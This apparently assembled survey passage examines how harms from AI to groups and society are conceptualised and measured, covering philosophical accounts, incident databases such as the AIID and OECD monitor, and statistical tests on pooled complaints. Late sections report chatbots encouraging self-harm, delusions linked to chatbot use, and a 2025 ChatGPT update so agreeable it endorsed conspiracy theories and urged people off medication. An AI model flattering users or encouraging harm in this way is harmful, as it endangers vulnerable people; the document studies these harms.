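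One reply is that people can hold an interest jointly. In an example from the encyclopedia, heavy traffic endangers a city's pedestrians. A single pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the pedestrians' combined interest may be large enough. This argument justifies a duty that no one person could claim, but only by adding up individual interests, which the objector never opposed.

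A football club is a harder case for individualists. The club's aim is to win, so it may have an interest in dropping a weak player. As a member, the player shares that interest, although he personally would rather play. The members have this interest only because the club has it, so adding up what each wants for himself would not reveal it. The same reasoning could apply to a court or a scientific journal. It works less well for women or an ethnic minority, who have no common aim of this kind.

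Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, gives a reply more useful for measurement, accepting that individuals are the ultimate source of value but denying that every evaluation must therefore count only individuals. Relations between groups can last for decades, because laws, habits and widespread beliefs support them. When women in some countries changed the roles of the sexes at home and at work in the twentieth century, they altered the choices open to people who had not yet been born. Nobody at the time could have listed those people or recorded the effect on each of them. An evaluation that measures only a policy's effects on individual members will therefore miss important effects on the group's status.

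On this view, researchers may need the group as a unit of analysis even though it is not an ultimate unit of value. Lyon's reasoning also limits which groups qualify. Lyon imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M have higher incomes than everyone else by coincidence. If surnames do not affect anyone's later chances, there is no group status to track. The lender's midnight shoppers are at first in much the same position. But if many lenders used the profile for years, membership in that group could begin to shape people's lives as older social categories do.

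Lyon's reply seems the best of these because Lyon accepts the objector's principle and still gives a reason to measure more than effects on known individuals. But the reply depends on the causal claim that a group's status shapes later lives, and that claim needs evidence.

### Being harmed and being wronged

Some complaints about AI do not depend on anyone ending up worse off. Feinberg distinguished harming someone from wronging them, that is, treating them in a morally indefensible way. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) applies this distinction to software. Suppose a company's hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, but she gets a job she prefers elsewhere and would have turned the first one down anyway. The rejection left her no worse off, but the company still wronged her. Conversely, a justified layoff or the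 right dose of radiation for cancer can harm someone badly without wronging them.

Diberardino and colleagues criticize Smuha, among others, for requiring that a harm be wrongful. Anyone who looks only for wrongful setbacks will overlook both the applicant and the laid-off employee.

Diberardino and colleagues' most provocative example is a program that a large hospital system used to assign extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Diberardino and colleagues argue that white patients, who benefited, were also wronged because the system treated them unjustly. This is hard to accept, since someone who gains from an injustice has a reason to oppose it but not obviously a grievance of her own. Their argument is more persuasive for Black patients whose own care the program did not affect. These patients may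 also have been wronged, because they relied on a health system that discriminated against Black people, but a study of their health would not detect this wrong.

Legal scholars use the term expressive harm for a related complaint. A person suffers it when someone treats her according to a principle that expresses contempt, disregard or some other inappropriate attitude toward her. Suppose a clerk keeps a customer waiting for ten minutes. She loses the same ten minutes whether the clerk hasn't noticed her or thinks that people like her can wait, but in the second case the clerk has also treated her as an inferior. Despite its name, this extra element is closer to what Feinberg calls a wrong than a harm, and a researcher cannot convert it into minutes and add it to the delay.

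What an act expresses depends on how it makes sense in light of a community's history and other practices, as well as on what the person doing it had in mind. Racial segregation laws expressed contempt for Black Americans, whatever a given legislator privately felt. Because everyone understood this message, it degraded Black Americans' standing whether or not they believed it.

This public notion of meaning makes the idea easier to apply to AI, since a picture generator may have no attitudes to express. If a company knows that its program draws a minority as criminals and releases it without trying to fix the problem, that decision can express disregard for the minority. A demeaning picture that nobody intended or could have foreseen is a less clear case, because it looks more like an accident than an insult.

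If demeaning a group wrongs its members whatever happens next, research on effects cannot determine whether they have been wronged. Suppose researchers show 5,000 people AI-generated pictures that portray a minority as animals and find no change in what they believe or whom they would hire. This would be reassuring about the pictures' effects, at least over the period of the experiment, but the pictures would be no less demeaning. A larger sample would not show whether they wrong the minority, because the experiment measures only their effects on viewers. The fact that a picture is demeaning also does not show that it changes anyone's behavior.

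### What would count as evidence

To support Vedder's complaint, an investigator would compare what a profile implies about people with what is true of each of them. In the loan example, that means finding out how many of the 1,000 would repay. A lender that refuses them all can find this out only by lending to some of them at random. The investigator would also need to know which groups the software has formed, because an audit by race and sex would not identify midnight shoppers as a group.

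To show constitutive harm, researchers have to establish that the group has suffered a setback and that membership is part of who its members are. Surveys and interviews can help with the second. But Herstein treats feelings only as an indication of the harm and doubts that people can escape it by distancing themselves from the group. His account is therefore hard to test, since a survey that found indifference would not refute it. Researchers can at least avoid confusing his *de dicto* and *de re* claims. Following the same people for years shows whether they became worse off, while drawing a new sample of members each year shows how the group is doing as people join and leave.

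Assurance consists largely of beliefs about what other people believe, so a survey of prejudice alone would not measure it. Prejudice could stay the same while members of a minority came to think it was spreading. Researchers would need to ask members of the minority how they expect strangers to treat them, and check whether they have started to avoid certain streets, jobs or websites. Waldron's claim would gain support if assurance fell where AI-generated abuse was common and visible but held steady in similar places with little of it. If people's expectations and routines stayed the same in both kinds of place, that would count against the claim.

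Harm to a participatory good can be measured by the condition of the activity, such as how many people take part, whether they still respond to each other and whether newcomers join. An experiment would have to give the AI tool to whole forums, schools or towns and compare them with others that went without it. Giving it to half the members of one forum would reveal little, because if those members stopped answering questions, both halves would lose the forum and a comparison between them might show no difference.

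Normative individualists could accept any of these findings as a sign that people are being affected, but they would want to know how. Lyon's version calls for decades of data linking a group's status at one time to its members' lives later on. Such data do not yet exist for a recent technology, so researchers would have to rely on older cases, such as changes in how films or schoolbooks portrayed a group.

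A claim of expressive harm requires evidence about meaning, such as what a picture shows, how people have used similar images in the past, and what the company knew when it released the program. Researchers can also ask people who know that history, including members of the group, how they interpret the picture. A majority vote would not settle what it means, but the claim would be much weaker if most of them saw no insult. Researchers can then count how often the program produces such pictures, though the count alone would not measure how serious the wrong is.

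## How incident databases record harms to groups and society

An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system has allegedly caused harm. People looking into AI harms often start with one because developers seldom publish their own failures. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries.

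Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database (AIID), modeled it on aviation, where investigators record each failure so that the whole industry can learn from it. Unlike a plane crash, however, harm to society may have no date, place or list of victims.

AIID Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which in 2020 allegedly showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, several of whom work on the database, find it unclear whether the recommendations directly harmed the people who received them. But they see a considerable danger to society if polarized political debate online is itself a societal harm.

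### From news report to database entry

An AI Incident Database (AIID) entry begins when somebody submits a news article, court filing or similar document through a public web form. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 and has since grown to at least 1,600.

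The AIID's editors define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. They do not define harm strictly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), contributors need only a "plausible argument" that it occurred. The editors include cases like Incident 348, although their definition does not mention society and months of recommendations do not closely resemble an event.

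Editors keep all reports of the same event under one incident number. They have proposed recording a repeated failure as a "variant" of a known incident if the causes, harms and system match. Sometimes they put many related events into one entry because the press covers them as a single story, so an incident can be one car crash or a years-long disinformation campaign.

The OECD monitor is mostly automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event in which it could plausibly lead to an incident. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

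The monitor is several times larger than the AIID partly because it can record one event as several incidents. It processes articles in a four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can become a separate incident. It also includes general stories about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

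Incident 348 could be either an incident or a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD monitor's harm types include harm to the public interest, according to the codebook of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares incidents with corporate disclosures. The case is an incident if showing people false claims of fraud already harms the public interest, but a hazard if the harm is a loss of trust that may follow. It might also appear twice in the monitor if newspapers covered the story in two different weeks.

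The AIAAIC repository also includes harms from algorithms and automation that may not count as AI, and it records "issues" as well as incidents. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reports that the repository had more than 1,500 entries in 2024, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research and legal reports. The paper defines harm as physical, psychological or other damage to third parties from the use of such a system. Annotators can attach any number of harms to an entry, so an event that did several kinds of damage can stay in one entry. Some entries cover long periods, at least one of them several years.

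### What counts as an AI harm

Each database entry describes an incident, and someone has to identify the harm in that description. The most influential attempt to standardize this step is the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). Hoffmann and Frase developed it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) after annotating about 100 AIID incidents. Under this framework, an AI harm requires a harmed entity, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm.

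Harm is tangible if a third party could observe and verify it, like a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of trust, usually cannot be observed directly. One event can involve both, as when software helped the Dutch tax authority wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The resulting debts were a tangible harm, and treating a second nationality as a sign of fraud was an intangible one.

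When CSET applies the framework to the AIID, the type of harm determines how precisely annotators must be able to describe the victim. A tangible harm must fall on a specific entity that somebody could identify, such as patients misdiagnosed by a faulty diagnostic tool. For an intangible harm, the entity only has to be "characterizable", for instance by a shared race or experience. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of Google's advertising system, which showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names common among Black Americans.

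The lower standard covers representational harm, such as pictures that leave women out of engineering, but not tangible harm to statistical victims. Suppose such pictures discourage fifty girls from becoming engineers, and they earn less as a result. Lost income is a tangible harm, so its victims must be potentially identifiable, and no one could ever identify these girls. An annotator could record the pictures as an intangible harm to women, but could not record the lost income.

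Incident 348 involves an AI system, as the framework requires, and CSET's categories of intangible harm include misinformation and harm to democratic norms. It is harder to say who was harmed. The skeptical users are characterizable because they share an opinion, but they may not have been harmed. If the victim is the electorate, it is also characterizable, but only in the sense that any country's voters are.

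The direct link is the hardest requirement to meet. The framework doesn't require AI to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Comparing what YouTube recommended to different users can show how the algorithm behaved, but not what anyone came to believe or whether skeptics would have found the same videos through friends or a search. If a dozen other sources were also undermining trust in the election, trust might have fallen just as far without YouTube. This is the overdetermination problem again, and applying the test strictly would exclude many accumulative harms. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may ever be able to establish what would have happened without the AI system, but think databases should record such cases anyway, as aviation and cybersecurity do.

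CSET's annotators also record less about intangible harms. For a tangible harm, they note whether it happened, nearly happened or might happen. They dropped this distinction for intangible harms because news reports rarely contain enough detail to make it. Incident 348 would therefore get the same classification regardless of how many people's minds the recommendations changed, if any.

The definition of AI excludes some harms to groups. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race, and it underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm because the formula is not AI.

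### Categories and severity scores

The AIAAIC taxonomy has more categories for harms without an individual victim. It divides harm into nine types and 69 more specific harms. The societal and cultural type covers damage to how societies, communities and economies function. It includes stereotyping, which Abercrombie and colleagues define to include over-representing or under-representing a group, so the skewed pictures of engineers would qualify. It also includes information degradation, which is similar to epistemic pollution. Information degradation means creating or spreading false or poor information that leads people to hold false beliefs or distrust accurate information.

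The strain on peer review is harder to classify. "Public service delivery deterioration" covers public technology systems that perform badly, and a journal's volunteer reviewers are not a technology system. "Institutional trust loss", under the political and economic type, covers public institutions, and its definition mentions disinformation and over-dependence on technology rather than overwork. If an annotator chose either one, the entry would describe a different problem.

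"Information degradation" fits Incident 348 best, because it includes spreading false information as well as creating it. "Electoral interference" fits less well, despite its name, because Abercrombie and colleagues define it as generating false or misleading information, and YouTube only recommended videos that other people had made.

AIAAIC's annotators also mark each harm, including societal harms, as actual or potential, so they can record doubt in a way that CSET's annotators cannot. A harm is actual if the published sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The label depends on how the sources describe the event. If one journalist writes that YouTube damaged trust in the election and another writes that it may have done so, the same evidence can lead to different labels.

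The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to AIID entries. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, by the tracker's developer (Mylius, 2025), describes how a language model reads the reports on each incident, summarizes them and identifies the harms. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to errors. The ten categories of harm, mostly taken from CSET, include physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and harm to democratic norms. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

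Machine classification makes it practical to process the whole database and reprocess it whenever the categories change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 1,600 incidents. But spot checks suggested that roughly 20 percent of incidents may have a severity score one or two points away from a human's, and some differed by more. On a five-point scale, a two-point error can make a moderate harm appear negligible or catastrophic. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories, which matter most for harms to society. The tracker's developers have not yet completed a systematic validation study, and they describe its trends as indicative.

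Incident 348 could plausibly receive one score for harm to democratic norms and another for toxic or malicious content. Adding these scores, or comparing either with the score for a car crash, would make no sense because Mylius does not claim that a 4 in one category is as bad as a 4 in another. It is also unclear whether the democratic score should cover one recommendation to one user, which is negligible, or all the recommendations together, which might be serious. To choose a number, a rater would have to know how many people watched the videos and how much their trust changed, and a news report is unlikely to include the change in trust.

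### Unclear dates, repeated events and disagreement

Incident databases sort entries by date, but many harms to groups have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch benefits scandal, where it is unclear when the discriminatory parts of the software came into use. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because some of the accused families lost their children to foster care. The AIID entry is dated September 1, 2018. Journalists discovered the system that year, so the date seems to reflect when the harm came to light.

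Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem. The AIID has one entry for Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, a campaign that involved many separate acts and was still changing when Paeth and colleagues wrote. It has another for a single deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) that targeted Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. The whole campaign and the single deepfake each count as one incident.

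Some harms are better described as standing conditions than as a series of deliberate acts like the campaign. They are ongoing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear start, end or single event. For example, a recommendation algorithm might steadily favor misleading videos. Such a harm can enter a database when somebody collects data, compares what different users see and publishes the result. The entry therefore depends on when the research happened, and a harm that nobody studies goes unreported however long the algorithm has been running.

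When a harm recurs, it is unclear how many entries it should have. A translation program can produce the same gender bias for every user, and a popular chatbot can mislead thousands of people even if it rarely makes things up. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in 10,000 does harm, it gives 10,000 harmful answers a day, several times the number of incidents in the AIID. Recording each one would add too many entries for the database to handle, while recording them all as one incident would hide how many there were. The editors' proposal to link variants to a known incident would help, but someone would still have to report the variants.

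Annotators also disagree about whether harm occurred at all. In the CSET project, they agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. One incident involved a Scottish soccer club whose automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others might say it distressed the fans or the referee. Feinberg's distinction between disappointment and harm would settle whether the fans were harmed, but whether the referee was depends on how the incident affected him.

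Better definitions reduce such disagreement without removing it. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Abercrombie and colleagues had volunteers make more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds of tests, and revised the taxonomy where the answers diverged. Such revisions can make annotators more consistent, but annotators who agree could still be wrong about whether a harm occurred.

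Paeth and colleagues write that aggregate and societal harms are perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare, and among the most pressing to identify. They conclude that anyone who runs a database must decide how to substantiate harm to society "absent clear harm to individuals". They include such cases themselves, which preserves the reports but does not settle whether harm occurred.

### Who appears as harmed

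The databases record many harms other than injuries. In early 2022, only 24 percent of AIID incidents concerned physical health and safety, while harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. However, a violation of civil liberties often has an individual victim, such as someone the police arrest by mistake. These figures classify incidents by the kind of harm, so finding out who suffered it takes a separate analysis.

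Richards and colleagues did such an analysis for all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. They developed their own categories of harmed party and allowed more than one per incident. The public appeared in 39 percent of incidents, users of the system in 35 percent and vulnerable individuals in 34 percent. "The public" here means people harmed during ordinary civic activities that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down the street or taking part in an election, rather than society as a whole.

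There is a category for nature but none for society. Incident 348 would have to go under users, as the people who received the recommendations, or under the public, as voters. Either way, a societal harm would be recorded as a collective one, the sum of what happened to many individuals. *Whose Risks Count?* has a category for society, but its coders record only the subject that was most directly harmed, and they must classify any specific part of a population as a group. If they decided that the skeptical users were the most directly harmed, they would not record the harm to the electorate.

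Labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can also blur the difference between harm to a group and harm to one of its members. Its *Minorities* page lists incidents that harmed minorities. One concerns a Microsoft image generator that allegedly produced violent pictures of members of minority groups. Another is the false arrest of Randal Reid, a man in Georgia, after police in Louisiana relied on a mistaken facial-recognition match. Counting the entries under this label would treat both as the same kind of harm, although the pictures may have done representational harm to whole groups and the arrest injured one man.

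In a larger analysis, *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to apply a fixed set of questions to 5,300 reports on 1,200 AIID incidents. The model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities with 98 percent accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. Harm was up to three times as high for certain combinations of identities, namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of color and upper-class political elites.

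The finding about political elites calls for caution. Politicians may well be frequent targets of deepfakes, but they also get into the news more easily than most people. The analysis cannot separate these explanations because it covers only reported incidents. The 98 percent figure measures how well the model extracted information from the reports, so it does not show that the reports represent everyone whom AI has harmed.

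The most detailed evidence on harms beyond the individual comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents that affected or endangered minors. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. After a pilot phase, two team members independently coded each incident and then resolved their differences. They could assign each incident one harm to an individual or small group and one harm to a population or institution.

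To check reliability, the team compared the two coders' original answers on 150 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha for categories of harm was 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

At the individual level, the most common categories were harms to representation, dignity and social identity (475 incidents) and psychological harms (409). Most of the 475 involved sexualized images or sexual exploitation. At the population level, 476 incidents fell under representation and toxicity, of which 467 involved toxic content and only two involved stereotyping. Another 24 incidents concerned misinformation and the information ecosystem, and the specific harm "erosion of trust in public information" had no cases.

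AI may stereotype children and erode trust in public information more often than incident records indicate. Each incident could have only one population-level harm, so a sexualized picture that also reinforced a stereotype might count only as toxic content. A news story about a child is also unlikely to discuss trust in public information.

Coders were supposed to assign a population-level harm to every incident and did so for all but two of the 1,331, so the study also does not show that nearly every incident harms society. When pupils at a school in Spain used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, coders recorded sexualization as the individual harm and toxic content as the population-level harm. When a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the population-level harm they recorded was damage to public health. These codes point to possible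 wider effects, but the evidence in both cases is about particular children. Only 110 incidents have a population-level harm without an individual one. The reporting on those incidents did not support an individual category, but individuals may still have been harmed.

### Why a count is not a rate

A harm appears in a database only if somebody notices it and connects it to AI. A record of it must then survive and reach someone who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues compare these steps to a funnel. The incidents most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. Their example of the opposite extreme is a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can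 afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

The contents of the AI Incident Database (AIID) are consistent with the idea that journalists are more likely to report harms with someone to blame, and often an identifiable victim, than diffuse harms such as a slow decline in trust. In Richards and colleagues' data, the system's developer or deployer was known in all but 9.4 percent of incidents. About 80 percent of those exceptions involved deepfakes, which usually have a recognizable victim even when their maker is anonymous. The database's coverage also depends on language and on contributors' interests. In March 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were English-language articles. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and Richards and colleagues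 think this may partly reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit.

In simplified form, the number of entries depends on three things:

entries = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

Differences in reporting can make a rarer harm look more common in an incident database. In a hypothetical example, self-driving cars injure 200 people in a year, and half of the injuries reach the database. Recommendation algorithms mislead people a million times, but only one case in 100,000 reaches it. The database then has 100 entries for cars and 10 for recommendations, so cars seem to do harm ten times as often, although the algorithms did it 5,000 times as often. Like any count, this comparison ignores severity.

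Comparing incident counts from one year to the next is safer if the chance of an incident being recorded stays the same, because the bias then cancels out. But that chance often changes as journalists take up or drop a subject. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, recorded incidents rose much faster than the estimated number of harmful conversations. The AIID had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. From usage data and OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, or by about two-thirds. Meanwhile, conversations in which users sought help with self-harm or suicidal thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot responded harmfully fell from about 60 percent to a third.

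These estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave 59 percent weight to the conclusion that exposure was growing while harm per conversation was falling. The AIID count could not have shown this, because it doesn't include conversations that went well.

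It is also unclear what to count when a harm is societal. In Incident 348, the unit of exposure could be a recommendation, a viewer or an election, so the same facts might amount to harm in a tiny fraction of recommendations, a small share of viewers, or the only election that took place. An ongoing condition has no natural number of occurrences, so the number of entries would depend on how editors divided it up, even if every journalist and contributor reported everything they should.

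Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound for most harms, useful mainly when better data are missing. If a harm is common enough to detect across a population, or too diffuse or private for people to report, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. For Incident 348, that would mean measuring how many people saw the videos and whether they trusted the election less than similar people who hadn't seen them.

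## Finding group patterns in individual reports and usage data

An incident database covers many different systems, and nobody knows how many people used each one, so a count of incidents seldom shows how common a harm is. Reports are more informative when they all concern one system and somebody knows who its users are. Suppose a bank that uses software to decide on mortgages refuses a woman whose finances look sound. She can't tell whether the bank would have lent to a similar applicant of another race or age. If hundreds of refused applicants send their details to one place, someone comparing them may find a pattern that no applicant could have seen alone.

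### Comparing reports with the population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test starts with a reference population of everyone who could have suffered the harm, such as all the bank's mortgage applicants or everyone who received a certain vaccine. Whoever runs the test must know each group's share of this population. Groups can overlap, so the same applicant may be counted among women, people under 35 and women under 35.

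The test compares each group's share of the population with its share of the reports. If a group makes up 10 percent of applicants but files 20 percent of the reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of two. A slight excess might mean only that some people complain more readily, so the researchers choose a factor, β, that they consider large enough to matter. The null hypothesis, which is the claim that the test tries to reject, is then

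share of reports < β × share of population

With β at 1.75, a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants gets flagged only when there is strong evidence that its long-run share of reports is above 17.5 percent.

The method works less well for large groups. If women are half of all applicants, they would be overrepresented by only a factor of two even if they filed every report. At β = 1.75, the test would flag them only with strong evidence that they file more than 87.5 percent of the reports.

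### From reports to relative risk

A group can file many reports without suffering much harm. The measure that matters is relative risk, the rate of harm in the group divided by the rate in the whole population. To get from reports to relative risk, Dai and colleagues need an assumption about how readily people report. They assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the whole population does.

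The rest is short. A group's rate of reporting is its rate of harm multiplied by its number of reports per harm. Dividing this by the same equation for the whole population gives

relative rate of reporting = relative risk × relative number of reports per harm

The left-hand side is the same as the group's overrepresentation, because a group that reports at 1.75 times the average rate also files 1.75 times its share of the reports. If the test shows that this figure is at least β, and the last term is at most b, then

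relative risk ≥ β / b

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.4, which means the group suffers the harm at least 40 percent more often than average.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them in the group. It wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, and one in five of them reports it, making 200 reports. The group files 35 of these, or 17.5 percent. If wrongly refused members of the group are 25 percent more likely to report than wrongly refused applicants overall, one in four of them reports, so their 35 reports represent 140 wrongful refusals. The bank would then have wrongly refused 14 percent of the group, compared with 10 percent of all applicants.

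### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and people who run a reporting system want to know about a problem as soon as the evidence is good enough. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If they repeat it after every report, the chance of a false alarm grows, and eventually they will get one. A sequential test uses a stricter threshold to keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen level, which Dai and colleagues set at 10 percent.

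Their preferred version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever turning $1 into $10. Reaching $10 is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis at the 10 percent level.

Suppose the group makes up 10 percent of the population and β is 2, so the gambler should break even if 20 percent of reports come from the group. One suitable bet makes the money grow by 40 percent when a report comes from the group and shrink by 10 percent when it doesn't. If the group really files 40 percent of the reports, $1 typically becomes $10 after about 32 of them. (The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.)

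Testing many groups also creates more chances of error. Dai and colleagues address this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of groups. With 100 groups, the gambler has to turn $1 into $1,000 before the test flags a group. Because winnings compound, this takes only about 97 reports in this example, compared with 32 without the correction.

### Vaccines and mortgages

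Dai and colleagues first tried the method on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database of reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. Doctors now know that COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived.

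With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. With other versions of the test and higher values of β, it took between 34 and 111 reports to flag the men and between 256 and 612 to flag the boys. Studies that singled out young men appeared only later.

Dai and colleagues chose β = 2 because they assumed, separately from the assumption about b, that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. If so, false reports alone cannot explain a group being overrepresented by more than a factor of two, and at least some of its cases must be real. Case studies by doctors also helped, because they had already suggested which side effect to look for.

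Mortgages were a harder case. Dai and colleagues had no complaints to work with, so they simulated them from real data on 2019 applications to three large US lenders. They defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. When every refused applicant reported, the betting test needed an average of 519 reports to flag its first group at β = 1.2 and nearly 10,000 at β = 1.8. The groups it flagged first suffered the harm 65 percent more often than average at β = 1.2 and 89 percent more often at β = 1.8.

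Even a correct flag doesn't prove discrimination. The researchers counted refusals of financially healthy people as a share of *all* the group's applicants. That share is higher in a group with a larger proportion of financially healthy applicants, even if the lender refuses such people at the same rate in every group. A flag is still a good reason to investigate the lender, as Dai and colleagues suggest.

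### People who report too much or too little

The mortgage simulations also show what happens when applicants whom the bank had more reason to refuse are more likely to report. In one simulation, refused applicants with healthy finances reported 90 percent of the time and those in the worst financial shape 10 percent of the time. In another, Dai and colleagues reversed these rates. With the reversed rates, the test raised an alarm sooner, after 403 reports instead of 638 at β = 1.2. A faster version of the test, whose error guarantee holds only for large samples, did badly with the reversed rates. At β = 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5 percent above that of the population.

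In that simulation, one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.7 times the overall ratio. Putting 2.7 into the formula gives a relative risk of at least about 0.6 (1.6/2.7), which is not evidence of extra harm. The betting test flagged groups whose risk was 71 percent above average, but the formula did not guarantee that their risk was above average at all. Nobody can calculate b from the reports alone, because that requires knowing how many people were harmed but didn't report it.

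The assumption about b guards only against groups that report too much. If a group suffers a harm twice as often as average but its members report it half as readily, its share of the reports equals its share of the population and the test does not detect the harm. People may not report a harm because they distrust the reporting system, have never heard of it, or are prevented by the harm itself.

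People with delusions linked to chatbots seem less likely than those around them to describe a loss of insight, roughly an inability to recognize that one is ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of mental harm that people had sent to a support group. Ninety-five came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found descriptions of lost insight in 60 percent of the second-hand accounts but only 22 percent of the first-hand ones.

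Morrin and colleagues suggest that people with little insight may not recognize or report their own delusions, although relatives may also be more likely to write about severe cases. All four deaths by suicide appear in second-hand accounts, so a system that accepted reports only from users would have missed them. Because the accounts are unverified and came from people who wanted to report harm, Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early warning and do not use them to estimate how common such delusions are or to judge whether chatbots cause them.

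### From a test to a reporting system

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system built around such reports. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, including a user's family or the patients of a doctor who uses it. An administrator would pool the reports over time and act if certain patterns appeared. Reports could also include free text and chat transcripts. Free text might reveal a problem nobody had thought of, whereas the 2025 test needs someone to define the harm in advance.

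Pooling complaints matters because an office can handle each one properly and still miss a pattern across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. In contrast, the agencies that run VAERS look for side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular vaccine.

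It is less clear who should run such a system for AI. A developer knows when it changed its product and can fix a fault quickly, but it can also keep the findings to itself. An outside organization can go to the press or to court, but it lacks usage data and often runs out of money. Either could receive a great many organized complaints or hardly any. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no such public system for AI in mainstream use.

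For now, people mostly report problems on social media. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT so agreeable that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. But that fault affected all kinds of users, and they could illustrate it with funny or shocking posts. A fault that affects only a few people and is hard to show in a screenshot might never attract attention.

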